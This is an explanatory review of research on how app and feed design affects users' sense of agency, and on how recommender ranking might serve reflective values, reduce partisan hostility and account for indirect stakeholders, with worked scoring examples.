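Trials of redesigned interfaces usually measure some combination of time spent, felt control and satisfaction. People often talk as if less time means more control and a happier user. Psychologists call felt control a sense of agency, meaning a person's experience of initiating their own actions.

For *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021), Kai Lukoff and co-authors surveyed 120 American users of YouTube's mobile app who had each watched at least three hours in the past week. Each person named three things that made them feel most in control of their time on YouTube and three that made them feel least in control. Participants mentioned a specific feature in 467 of their answers.

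Respondents mentioned recommendations most often, and 77% of those mentions were about feeling less in control. The figure was 87% for autoplay and 98% for advertisements. Search mostly helped people feel in control, and nobody who mentioned subscriptions said that they reduced control. Playlists also helped, partly because they end and so gave people a good place to stop. Respondents were split almost evenly on notifications. Some couldn't resist them, while others said that an alert about a new video saved them from checking the app.

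Better predictions would solve only part of the problem. Irrelevant recommendations always made people feel less in control, but relevant ones also did about half the time, because people watched them and then wished they hadn't. When a video tempted them but conflicted with their longer-term goals, a few users marked it "Not interested", which was untrue but was the only way to tell YouTube to stop recommending it.

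The survey measured people's beliefs about what caused their behaviour, and those beliefs may be biased. People credited their own willpower in 28 answers about feeling in control but blamed it in only one answer about lacking control. They may be quicker to blame autoplay for time they regret than to credit it for time they enjoy.

The researchers then asked 13 YouTube users in Seattle to sketch changes to the app and to rank mock-ups offering different amounts of control. One set showed unlimited recommendations, three recommendations with a button for more, or none at all. People wanted no recommendations when they imagined coming for something specific, such as a recipe, but preferred to let YouTube guide them when they imagined wanting to relax. How much control people want evidently depends on why they opened the app, which a fixed design cannot take into account.

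### Facebook without its feed

Users had already begun to redesign Facebook for themselves. In February 2018 Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues (2020), in *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'*, found 50 browser extensions that promised to help people control their Facebook use, more than half of which hid the newsfeed. Nobody had tested whether such changes worked. The researchers recruited 58 students at Oxford who felt that Facebook often distracted them, and assigned each of them at random to one of three versions of the site:

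- Facebook asked why they had come, and after one to three minutes a banner reminded them of their answer. The banner slowly grew until they pressed a snooze button.
- The newsfeed disappeared, but the rest of the site still worked.
- The background changed from light grey to white. This was the comparison group, because a new colour should make no real difference but would still let participants see that something had changed.

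The study lasted six weeks, with the changes in place only for the middle two. Software on the students' laptops recorded what they did, which is more reliable than asking people how long they spend online.

Both the reminders and removing the feed helped students stay on task and use Facebook more as they had intended. Students who got reminders scrolled less, made fewer and shorter visits, and spent less time on the site. Students without the feed scrolled less, made shorter visits, and liked fewer posts. But the reminders often annoyed people, and some students without the feed feared they were missing information.

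So the reminders cut time on the site and helped people keep to their intentions, but made the site less pleasant to use. The fear of missing out is harder to judge. It may be an anxiety that Facebook benefits from, in which case a designer might reasonably hope it would fade. But hiding the feed also hides a friend's long post along with the distractions, so a student may concentrate better but know less about how their friends are doing.

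Lyngs and colleagues call the study exploratory. Its 58 participants had all volunteered for research on "Facebook distraction", and each of the three groups had about 19 members. The software recorded only what they did in one browser on a laptop, so it would have missed anyone who checked the feed on a phone instead.

### One app with two modes

If people want different amounts of control at different times, a designer could let them switch. Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *SwitchTube* with an Android app for watching YouTube videos. They first surveyed 606 American YouTube users and found that 40% were already trying to take more control of their time on the site and 8% planned to start within a month. Another 45% felt in control and had no plans to change. The researchers then recruited 46 participants for a three-week trial from those who wanted a change.

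Each participant used three versions of the app for a week each. The *Explore* version opened on an endless page of popular videos, played the next video automatically and showed related ones underneath. The *Focus* version opened on a search box, hid recommendations unless the user turned them on, and had no autoplay or related videos. The *Switch* version let participants toggle between the two. When they left the app, they rated that session from 1 to 7 in a short questionnaire.

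| Median result | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the app per week | 117 | 145 | 107 |
| Felt control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Fit with personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

People spent about a quarter longer in the Focus version than in Explore, but they also felt more in control, more satisfied and closer to their goals, and all three differences were statistically significant. Judging Focus by screen time alone would miss these benefits. In Explore, people started more videos (a median of 16.5, against 11) but spent less time on each. This resembles the difference in Kleinberg and colleagues' model between a moreish feed and one that stays interesting.

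Switch got the highest ratings, though its lead over Focus was statistically significant only for satisfaction. That is a little surprising, because people using Switch could leave Focus Mode with one tap. Lukoff and colleagues suggest that Focus Mode worked because the temptations didn't appear. Psychologists have found that people with good self-control tend to avoid temptation rather than resist it. Participants often searched in Focus Mode, watched what they had come for, and only then turned on Explore to see related videos.

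The comparison with Explore favors the other two versions because the researchers made Explore more distracting. They secretly added the word "viral" to every search, so someone looking for a turkey recipe would also get funny animals. YouTube doesn't do this, and it personalizes its recommendations, while SwitchTube could show only generally popular videos. Lukoff and colleagues expect that personal recommendations would have made Explore more satisfying but worse for people's goals, in which case those two ratings would have diverged.

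The Switch version also always came last, after people had spent two weeks getting used to the app. The time figures are even less certain. Participants had estimated that they watched YouTube on their phones for a median of 87 minutes a day, or about ten hours a week. The researchers didn't record whether this changed, so the extra half-hour in Focus may have replaced time on YouTube.

Some of these flaws came from YouTube's control over access. Its default quota for outside developers would have allowed about 100 searches a day across the whole study. The researchers applied for more but got no reply, and their contacts among Google's managers couldn't help, so they paid for a different Google search service. Independent researchers can test rough copies of an app like this, but only the company can run the same experiment on the real one.

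### Why people give up on timers

Most people who want to use their phones less start with the screen-time tools that Apple and Google build in. These show how long a person has used each app and can impose a daily limit. They work the same way for every app and don't change anything inside it.

A timer relies on the user to set a limit and then obey it when the app is most tempting. It also can't distinguish a lesson from a gossip video. In the SwitchTube survey, 37% of the changes people wanted were to spend less time on YouTube, while 51% concerned what they watched, such as more educational videos or fewer meaningless ones. Lukoff and colleagues calculate that the phone's own tools could help with only about 40% of these goals.

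It is also hard to decide how strict a tool should be. Apple's limit comes with a button for ignoring it, so people ignore it. A strict blocker has no such button, but eventually it blocks a tutorial or a group that someone needs, and they remove it. In trials of HabitLab, a tool that offered several levels of difficulty, people tended to start with hard restrictions and move to easier ones, always intending to go back. Researchers at Politecnico di Torino conclude that tools like these often fail in the long run, partly because so many people stop using them.

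The limit-setting tool in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's much larger experiment did reduce phone use over twelve weeks, which qualifies that conclusion somewhat. But this result is about time spent, and a timer may do less to improve how people feel about the time they still spend on their phones.

"Monitoring Screen Time or Redesigning It?" (Zhang, Lukoff and colleagues, 2022) directly compared monitoring people's time on Twitter with redesigning the timeline. The researchers built a Twitter app called Chirp and tested it with 31 people for four weeks. In some periods, the app had a dashboard of time spent and prompts to close it. In others, it had a redesigned timeline that, for instance, let people filter tweets and showed them when they had seen everything new. The timeline changes significantly increased people's sense of agency, while the dashboard and prompts did not. Participants tended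 to say that the time-monitoring features were for other people.

With 31 participants, a modest benefit from the dashboard could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the result fits the complaints about YouTube, which were mainly about features inside the app. *Beyond Self-Control*, a preprint that draws on psychology and interface research, argues more generally that distraction is only partly a matter of individual discipline. If so, abandoning a timer is not necessarily a sign of weak will, since the person may have had to keep resisting a design that the company could have changed.

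### From trials to products

These trials date from 2020 to 2023, and the apps have changed since. Lukoff and colleagues noted in 2023 that YouTube, Facebook and Instagram were copying TikTok's continuous short videos, the opposite of a search-first design. A Focus Mode suits people who come looking for something, but its benefit is less clear on an app that many people open without any aim.

Companies have often responded by adding more timers. In October 2025, YouTube introduced a daily limit on scrolling through Shorts, its short videos. Users set the limit themselves, and when they reach it they can dismiss the message and keep scrolling. Like Apple's, the limit is a weak restraint, but it applies only to Shorts and doesn't restrict the tutorials.

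Lukoff and colleagues suggest that designers could win over reluctant colleagues by pointing out that Focus didn't reduce viewing time. An executive would be right to find this unconvincing, because the comparison lacked personal recommendations. They also argue that companies should adopt designs that support agency even at some cost to the business. Policymakers would then need to provide the incentive, but so far their only evidence comes from small trials. All the participants in the SwitchTube trial wanted to change their habits, and the Oxford students had volunteered because Facebook distracted them. A default for everyone would also affect people like the 45% in the survey who were content, and some of them would find a search box a nuisance.

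A larger trial on a real platform could resolve many of these doubts. But it would still measure whether people did what they meant to do, so it would count as a success someone who opened the app to watch strangers being ridiculed and quickly found such videos through search. Focus Mode also does little to help users see a friend's essay unless they think to look for it. Once they switch back to Explore, the ranking score again determines what appears first.

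## Can a ranking algorithm serve what users value on reflection?

The ranking score is a weighted sum of predictions, such as whether a user will click on a post or reply to it. A company could add a prediction of whether the user will be glad to have seen the post. It would first have to find out what its users are glad to have seen, which their recorded behaviour shows only in part.

Designers of a ranking algorithm also have to decide which values it should serve. Stray and colleagues list 32 that bear on recommender systems, from entertainment and inspiration to factual accuracy, care for others and environmental sustainability. They drew on four earlier lists and a workshop of about 40 people from universities, companies and civil society. Almost all the participants came from the United States. The researchers expected this and added ideas from elsewhere, including African philosophical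 traditions that emphasise bonds between people. They don't rank the values or claim that everyone shares them.

### Where a value can enter

A designer can act on a value at several points in the system. The table applies Stray and colleagues' account to the friend's long essay from the opening example. The changes in the last column are invented.

| Point in the system | What designers decide | A change that might help the essay |
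|---|---|---|
| Item pool | Which posts the software considers at all | Always include recent posts from close friends |
| Features | What the software records about each post | Detect that a writer is asking for support |
| Objective | Which predictions count, and how much | Add a prediction that the reader will call the post worthwhile |
| Controls | What users can tell the system | Let users ask to see more from a particular friend |
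| Evaluation | Which results decide whether a change stays | Check regularly how many friends' posts people see |

Features are hard to get right because a post's topic is a poor guide to its worth. A post about football may invite friends to watch a match together, which serves connection, or report the score, which serves knowledge. Software can easily identify the topic, but predicting how a particular reader will relate to the post is still an open problem.

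Evaluation matters because large companies change their feeds constantly. If one team shows people more of their friends' posts, a team working on video could undo the improvement without noticing. Companies therefore set "guardrails", which limit how much a later change may reduce a measure they want to protect.

Stray and colleagues end with eight open problems. The first is that there is no agreed process for choosing values and settling conflicts between them. The field also lacks good measures of many values, controls that people want to use, feedback other than behaviour, ways to optimise for long-term outcomes, and solid evidence of recommenders' effects. The last two concern cooperation between companies and outside researchers, and between engineers and lawmakers.

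### Asking whether a post was worthwhile

The most direct way to learn whether people value a post is to ask them. Facebook has asked users whether a post was "worth your time", and YouTube asks viewers to rate videos. A company can survey only a small fraction of its users, so it trains a model on their answers. The model uses data about the post, the user and the user's behaviour to predict how any user would answer about any post. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop that included staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys.

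Suppose the platform in the opening example does the same. Its model gives post A, the angry argument, a 0.2 chance of being called worthwhile, and gives post B, the essay, a 0.7 chance. The engineers give this prediction a weight of w, so the scores become:

score of A = 1.05 + 0.2w

score of B = 0.40 + 0.7w

When w is 0, the argument scores 0.65 more than the essay, and each unit of w narrows the gap by 0.5. The essay therefore ranks higher once w exceeds 0.65 ÷ 0.5 = 1.3. A weight much smaller than the 10 given to a reply is enough because, in this example, readers are far more likely to call a post worthwhile than to reply to it.

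A real model's predictions for A and B would be closer together. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even a model that predicted the true chances exactly would fall short of 1, because people with the same chance of saying yes still give different answers. It would reach about 0.5 on a feed with equal numbers of posts like A and B. On the same feed, a well-calibrated model with a correlation of 0.2 would predict roughly 0.35 for A and 0.55 for B. The essay would then need a weight above 3.25.

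The company's engineers set w, just as they set the weight on replies. They can try several weights in experiments, but they need another measure to judge which is best. Most companies would probably choose retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, finding the weights that maximise retention takes many large, long experiments. Analysing past records is easier, but it confuses the effect of a post with differences between the people who saw it.

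A company that chooses w this way is also using the survey only to predict who will return. If it wants to serve users' judgement as an end in itself, it has to decide how much retention it is willing to give up, which no experiment can determine.

Using surveys in ranking can change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The effect on retention was less clear. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence.

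Meta reports in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) that a model trained on user surveys raised engagement, retention and satisfaction on Facebook's short videos. Viewers score each surveyed video out of five for how closely it matches their interests, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Social Media Today reports Meta's claim that the match between recommendations and users' true interests rose from 48.3% to more than 70%.

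Meta built the model to predict answers to this question, so a better match with those answers is weak evidence of anything else. The question is also narrower than whether something was "worth your time". Someone fascinated by a quarrel could truthfully rate it five out of five and still regret the time they spent on it.

### Inferring value from behaviour

Companies have far more clicks than survey answers, so some researchers try to infer what users value from their clicks. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat value as a hidden variable that can't be observed directly but affects what people do. Psychologists infer intelligence from test answers in much the same way. In this model, a user either values an item or doesn't, and the recommender should favor items the user probably values, given everything the user does with them.

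Designers cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the hidden variable represents value, curiosity or anger. The method therefore needs an *anchor*, an action whose relation to value the designer is willing to assume. Milli, Belli and Hardt applied the method to notifications that recommended tweets, on millions of Twitter accounts. They used the "See less often" button as their anchor, assuming that nobody clicks it on a notification they value.

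Some invented figures show how an anchor works in a simple case. Suppose users value half of their notifications and click "See less often" on 2% of the total, but never on one they value. The click rate among the notifications they don't value is then 4%. If the rate is 0.4% among notifications users replied to, a tenth of 4%, then about a tenth of those notifications were unwanted and users valued the other 90%. The same calculation works for retweets or video views, so one rare action can be used to estimate how often each common action indicates value.

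A simple calculation that uses clicks on "See less often" to estimate how many notifications were unwanted goes wrong if another action makes people more likely to click that button. Users often open a notification to find out what it is, and only then ask for fewer like it. If they click "See less often" on 3% of the notifications they open, the calculation implies that 75% of the opened notifications were unwanted.

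Milli and colleagues ran into this problem. One version of their model estimated a 0.32 probability that a user valued a notification they had clicked on, lower than its starting estimate of 0.5 before any data on behaviour. When they accounted for how clicking and opening affected use of the button, the estimate rose to 0.65. The estimate was 0.77 for watching a video and 0.93 for replying.

The method makes three assumptions about the anchor. It must carry information about value whatever else the user has done. It must not influence the user's other actions, which is reasonable if the anchor usually comes last. And once someone clicks "See less often", whether they had opened the notification first must not change the inference about value.

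When someone answers an angry argument with an insult, the model will count the reply as strong evidence that they value the argument, unless something else they do distinguishes the insult from other replies. The score could therefore still put the argument first. The "See less often" button can miss this, because a user who enjoys ridicule will never click it.

To check a measure of value, Milli and colleagues borrow five kinds of evidence from educational testing, and these would serve equally well for checking w:

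- The behaviours on record should cover enough of what people mean by value.
- People should act for the reasons the designer supposes. Some Twitter users "favourited" tweets only to bookmark them or to end a conversation.
- The results should fit together, so that a retweet counts for more than a click.
- They should agree with outside measures, such as surveys.
- Using the measure should have good consequences. If more people complain or leave, the designer should revise it.

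The study concentrated on the third. Its results are plausible, but it did not establish that users would agree with them.

Google has since put a related model into YouTube Shorts. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that the same viewing time can mean different things. Twenty seconds is most of a short clip but little of a three-minute video. One part of the model predicts behaviour from the video's length, the session and the user's habits. The model then uses the hidden value to account for behaviour that these factors don't predict.

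They also split the hidden value into three parts: how much of the video the person takes in, how readily the person responds, and whether the response is positive or negative. The ranking uses the first and third but leaves out readiness to respond, because a response isn't evidence of liking unless it is known to be positive. This handles angry replies more directly than a single hidden value does.

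In a 14-day test, the model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. Chang and colleagues don't define that measure, so the result may reflect viewers' enjoyment in the moment more than their later judgement. Still, the model's training data included survey answers and dislikes as well as viewing time. The company adopted the model for an early stage of ranking on a very large service.

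### Quality ratings and long-term results

A company can also rate the post itself, regardless of who is reading it. Paid raters might label posts as informative or as clickbait, and a model can then learn to label the rest. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, viewing time was down by 0.5%, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

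Facebook found a similar reversal when it removed many quality ratings from the ranking for a random group of users. A month later these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies typically test a new feature for one or two weeks. A test of that length would have favoured the worse feed in both cases.

These examples suggest that quality is good for business, and most of the workshop's participants believed that many quality ratings improve retention. But the ratings that helped most at Facebook targeted clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements, which few people defend. Demoting those is different from promoting a thoughtful essay. *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (2026) introduces a score for how deeply a short video presents information, and reports that the lists from 13 recommenders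 scored about as well as random ones. Engagement ranking apparently neither favors nor disfavors depth, at least in that dataset.

Dropping engagement ranking altogether does not guarantee quality. In a 2020 experiment, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a feed ordered mostly by time. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% and 20% respectively. The usual ranking had used quality ratings as well as predictions of engagement, and the new feed dropped both.

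Retention is a better sign of what users value on reflection than viewing time, since opening an app is more of a decision than watching the next video. But a student may come back every evening because everyone else is there. To find out whether a feed is good for people, a company has to measure something like well-being, and such measures barely change when the product does. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 "meaningful social interactions" ranking and found no difference in well-being between people who had the ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, and general well-being did not change.

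Cunningham and colleagues caution against concluding that feeds have no effect on well-being. Feed experiments change one person's feed while the rest of that person's world stays the same, and they miss any change in what people choose to post. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people, such as those with eating disorders whose feeds fill up with diet videos. Platforms had more success with narrow aims, such as protecting teenagers from unwanted contact by strangers.

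Some engineers hope to optimise directly for the long term with reinforcement learning, which would plan a sequence of recommendations over days or weeks. Stray and colleagues see promise in this, for example in education, where each lesson builds on the last. But a system that plans further ahead has more chance to reshape its users' tastes, so choosing the right goal for it matters more.

### Controls that people use

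A company can let users set the ranking themselves rather than guess what they value. But on most platforms, only a few percent of users ever touch a ranking control other than following accounts. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the feature on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

User satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether a control works. Stray and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were more satisfied with a feed that had controls, even though the controls had random effects. In another experiment, users who could set the diversity of their feed did not notice how diverse it was.

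Controls that people rarely use can still help everyone if a model learns from that use. Facebook trained a model on the rare occasions when people clicked the X in a post's corner to dismiss it. Adding the model's predictions to the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%.

Language models make new controls possible, such as Schuster and Lazar's proposed filter, which would let people describe what they care about in ordinary words. Participants in the 2024 workshop liked the general idea but doubted that people who ignore buttons would write whole sentences. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" feature takes less effort because it drafts the description and lets users correct it.

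*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users correct the interests it infers about them. A language model reads a person's recent activity and proposes interests, such as "Painting". The system checks each one against the person's history before showing it. Users can delete an interest or add a new one, and their corrections override later inferences. When a user adds an interest, the system searches for matching videos, raises their scores and can reserve a place for them near the top of the feed.

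In production, the average user got a matching video the same day for 80% of the interests they had just added. Some of those videos would have arrived anyway, but removing all the special steps in a randomized test cut same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points.

When 393 users rated the displayed interests, they judged about 88.5% of them accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% described things they had viewed without being personally interested. These made up roughly one in twenty of all displayed interests, so viewing habits were usually a fair guide to what interested people. They may be a worse guide to what people want more of.

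In a descriptive comparison by Guo and colleagues, users liked 11.55% of the recommended videos that matched an interest they had declared, and 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they spent 10% less time on the matching videos and skipped them slightly more often. A ranking based on viewing time would therefore place these videos lower, although users had asked for them and liked them more often. The two sets of videos may also have differed in length or in how well they matched users' interests.

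Topics are also a coarse way to express values. Someone who adds "politics" to their interests may get a quarrel as easily as a careful essay, and no topic covers "what my friend is worried about".

### Are survey answers any better than clicks?

Survey answers can be biased too. The people who answer differ from those who don't, and many give the answer that makes them look good. Wording also matters a great deal. Platforms got noticeably different results when they asked whether a post made the respondent angry than when they asked whether it would make *people* angry. Almost everyone chooses 4 or 5 on five-point scales, which may be why YouTube once offered a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

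The company can also choose a survey question that suits it. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that an innocuous question can be used to justify a controversial change. The company would then be presenting a decision it had already made as one that users supported.

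But clicks are also biased, because a small fraction of users produces most of them. A survey can improve a ranking if its errors differ from those in the engagement data, even when neither source is reliable alone. Researchers can also estimate which users are likely to answer a survey and correct for the resulting bias, which Chang and colleagues say has improved estimates of satisfaction.

Surveys are relatively hard to game because the company picks respondents at random, so a group that wants to promote a post cannot volunteer its opinion. The same group can like, report or block posts whenever it wants, which is why some platforms limit the influence of those signals. Creators can still game the model that predicts survey answers. If the model scores a sober tone highly, for example, they can present false claims in that tone. Stray and colleagues recommend continually checking predictions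 against new survey answers, which would show when the two no longer match.

Sparse data is the hardest problem to fix. A company can survey thousands of people about a popular video, but a friend's essay may reach only thirty readers, none of whom gets a survey. Survey models may therefore have the least data on the posts that matter most to a friendship, and have to predict their value from similar posts. Several platforms found that the same model could predict well for posts about cats but badly for posts about politics.

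### Ranking Twitter by what users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023; journal version 2025) is an outside audit of what happens when users' own answers determine the order of tweets. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed.

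Participants then saw the two sets of tweets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The newest tweets provide a baseline, because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from that baseline. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much answers about the newest tweets varied.

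| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Author's hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall, but the political tweets it selected were much angrier, and users wanted them less.

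Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated. They scored a tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person didn't want more, and built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets. The tweets in this feed expressed less anger, less partisanship and more happiness than those in Twitter's ranking.

Ranking tweets by what users said on reflection they wanted reduced partisanship almost entirely by removing tweets from the reader's political opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. In the model that divides each user into an impulsive and a reflective self, a platform should satisfy the reflective one. Here the reflective self seems to have been at least as partisan as the impulsive one.

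The re-ranking was exploratory and used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement. Users might welcome civil posts from opponents if the pool contained more of them. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and X has since changed its ranking. The audit also measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last. Other researchers changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between parties.

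Milli and colleagues also tried a small variation. Many tweets had tied scores, and instead of breaking the ties at random, they favoured tweets without hostility towards an out-group. This feed contained much less hostility, without showing people more of their own side. Users' answers still determined most of the order, but the researchers had added a rule against hostility that no user had asked for.

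## Can a feed take account of people other than its user?

Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which helped people they had not surveyed. A feed can affect such people even if they never open it. The man ridiculed in the angry argument may lose customers because of what strangers read about him. Someone with no account may live among neighbours whose feeds have led them to despise anyone who votes the other way. Value sensitive design calls these people indirect stakeholders, and a ranking score that adds up one user's predicted responses does not include the effects on them.

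Several research teams have tried to add such a term. Most have worked on hostility between American Democrats and Republicans, which political scientists already knew how to measure.

### From a questionnaire to a ranking

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) describe a general method for expressing a social goal as what they call a "societal objective function", a form that a ranking algorithm can use. They take a measure that social scientists have already tested, turn it into rules for rating posts by hand, and then give the same rules to a language model, which can rate far more posts than people could.

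Their measure came from a study of 32,059 people that tested ways to make American politics less hostile. It covers eight attitudes:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices, such as rejecting a lost election
- support for political violence
- willingness to vote for a candidate who acts undemocratically
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
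- reluctance to have friends in the other party
- doubt about facts that suit the other side

The original questions were about people's attitudes, so the researchers adapted them to posts by rating how strongly each post would promote each attitude in its readers, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (strongly). For dislike of the other party, they looked for name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post with neither got 1, a post with one got 2, and a post with both got 3. The eight ratings add up to a total between 8 and 24.

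A platform can subtract this total from its usual score:

new score = ranking score − k × social score

For a quality it wants to encourage, it would add the term instead. Suppose the angry argument is about politics and gets 3 for dislike, 3 for opposing cooperation, 2 for distrust and 1 for everything else, which makes 13. The friend's essay gets the minimum of 8. With the ranking scores from the opening example:

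score of A = 1.05 − 13k

score of B = 0.40 − 8k

The essay comes first once k exceeds 0.65 ÷ 5 = 0.13. Engineers choose k, as they do every other weight, but they can't choose it by checking which value pleases users most, because the term is meant to benefit other people. Jia and colleagues avoided this choice in their trials by sorting posts by the social score alone.

GPT-4 followed the rules fairly well. On 200 test posts, its totals correlated at 0.75 with the researchers' totals. But on support for undemocratic practices, its agreement with the researchers was slightly worse than chance. Only about 1% of the posts expressed that attitude, so the errors hardly affected the order of the posts, but these may be the posts that are most important to democracy to identify correctly.

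### What readers felt afterwards

In March 2023 the researchers randomly assigned 1,380 Democrats and Republicans to seven groups. Six groups each read 60 real political posts in a different version of a mock feed, and the seventh saw no feed. Everyone then rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The table shows how much each group disliked the other party, compared with people whose feed put the most popular posts first.

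| What people saw | Difference in dislike (degrees) |
|---|---|
| No feed | −8.1 |
| Most hostile posts last | −5.0 |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| Hostile posts replaced | −4.5 |
| Hostile posts behind a warning | −3.2 (not significant) |
| Balance of left and right | −1.0 (not significant) |

Putting hostile posts last reduced dislike by a quarter of a standard deviation. But showing the newest posts first worked almost exactly as well, and people who saw no posts felt warmest. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against ranking by engagement than for the new score. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the newest-first result but note that platforms may still prefer a method that lets them curate.

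The warnings made more people feel that the platform threatened free speech, while quietly moving posts down did not. The benefits appeared mainly among people with weak party loyalties, and no version changed support for undemocratic practices. In June 2023 the researchers repeated the test on 558 people using GPT-4's ratings, and the effect was again a quarter of a standard deviation.

This was a strong dose, because every post was political and people answered the questions straight after reading. According to figures that Jia and colleagues cite, politics makes up about 6% of tweets and 2% of Facebook posts.

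### Changing X without asking X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on a real feed without the platform's cooperation, which such a test would once have required. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. The researchers wrote a browser extension that intercepts X's "For You" feed and sends it to their server, where a language model rates the political posts. The extension then displays the feed in its new order. This adds about three seconds when the page first loads, including for the comparison groups.

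The 1,256 participants who finished were American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. They took part for ten days in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, and the researchers did not change any feeds for the first three days. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. About a third of political posts did, or roughly one in ten of all posts.

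The researchers ran two experiments at the same time. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treated group's feeds. In the other, with 529, it added about 11 hostile posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds. In both experiments, the comparison group's feeds kept their usual order.

A day after their experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group (margin of error 0.2 to 4.1), and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Both ranges nearly reach zero, but chance is unlikely to produce two similar effects in the predicted directions. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about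 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported about 5 points more. These differences had disappeared by the final survey.

The researchers found no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts, and concluded that any effect was probably small. But in the experiment that reduced hostility, participants reposted 0.46% of posts, against 0.74% in the comparison group. Although this difference could be noise, the experiment was too small to rule out a real fall of more than a third, which would matter to a company.

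Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X. The extension moved posts down the feed without deleting them, so participants could still scroll to them. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, who also worked on this experiment, told Northeastern University, citing concerns about censorship.

### Seventy-eight values at once

A feed that only reduces political hostility would not help the man in the argument if people ridicule him for his haircut. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) offer a much wider choice of values. They collected 145 values from six published lists, including the one by Stray, Halevy and colleagues. They then dropped any that a reader could not detect in a single post and merged those that usually appeared together, which left 78.

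Their browser extension lets X users give each value a weight between −1 and 1. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses the value, from 0 to 2, and the extension ranks posts by this formula:

score = sum of (rating × weight)

The researchers tested the model's ratings on 12 of the 78 values, with 30 posts for each. The model was right about whether a value was present 81% of the time, and its ratings were closer to the average human rating than a typical person's were.

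They then gave 257 X users ten minutes to adjust their feeds. The 44 who had the whole library changed the weights of about half the values in it. Most of them wanted more knowledge (72%), usefulness (57%) and wisdom (55%). Compassion and true friendship also had positive weights on average. Many wanted less spam (43%), less "collectivism" (43%) and less adherence to norms (41%). Some may have taken collectivism to mean a political doctrine rather than concern for the group, so the preference for less of it is weak evidence that users are selfish.

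When two chosen values conflict, the formula adds up the points for each. Users of the full library gave cheerfulness an average weight of 0.47 and honesty 0.28. If only those two counted, a thoroughly cheerful post with no honesty would score 2 × 0.47 = 0.94, and a friend's honest account of a miserable year would rank below it with 2 × 0.28 = 0.56. Few people would say on reflection that cheerfulness matters more than honesty, but users set the two sliders separately and nobody asked them to compare the two values.

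Users can correct such results by trial and error. One interviewee saw more politics after choosing some values, tried to work out which one was responsible, and looked for others to turn down. The weight people gave a value also depended on which other values were available. Equality averaged 0.50 among people who chose from a single short list but 0.07 among those who chose from the full library, perhaps because they used compassion and broad-mindedness instead.

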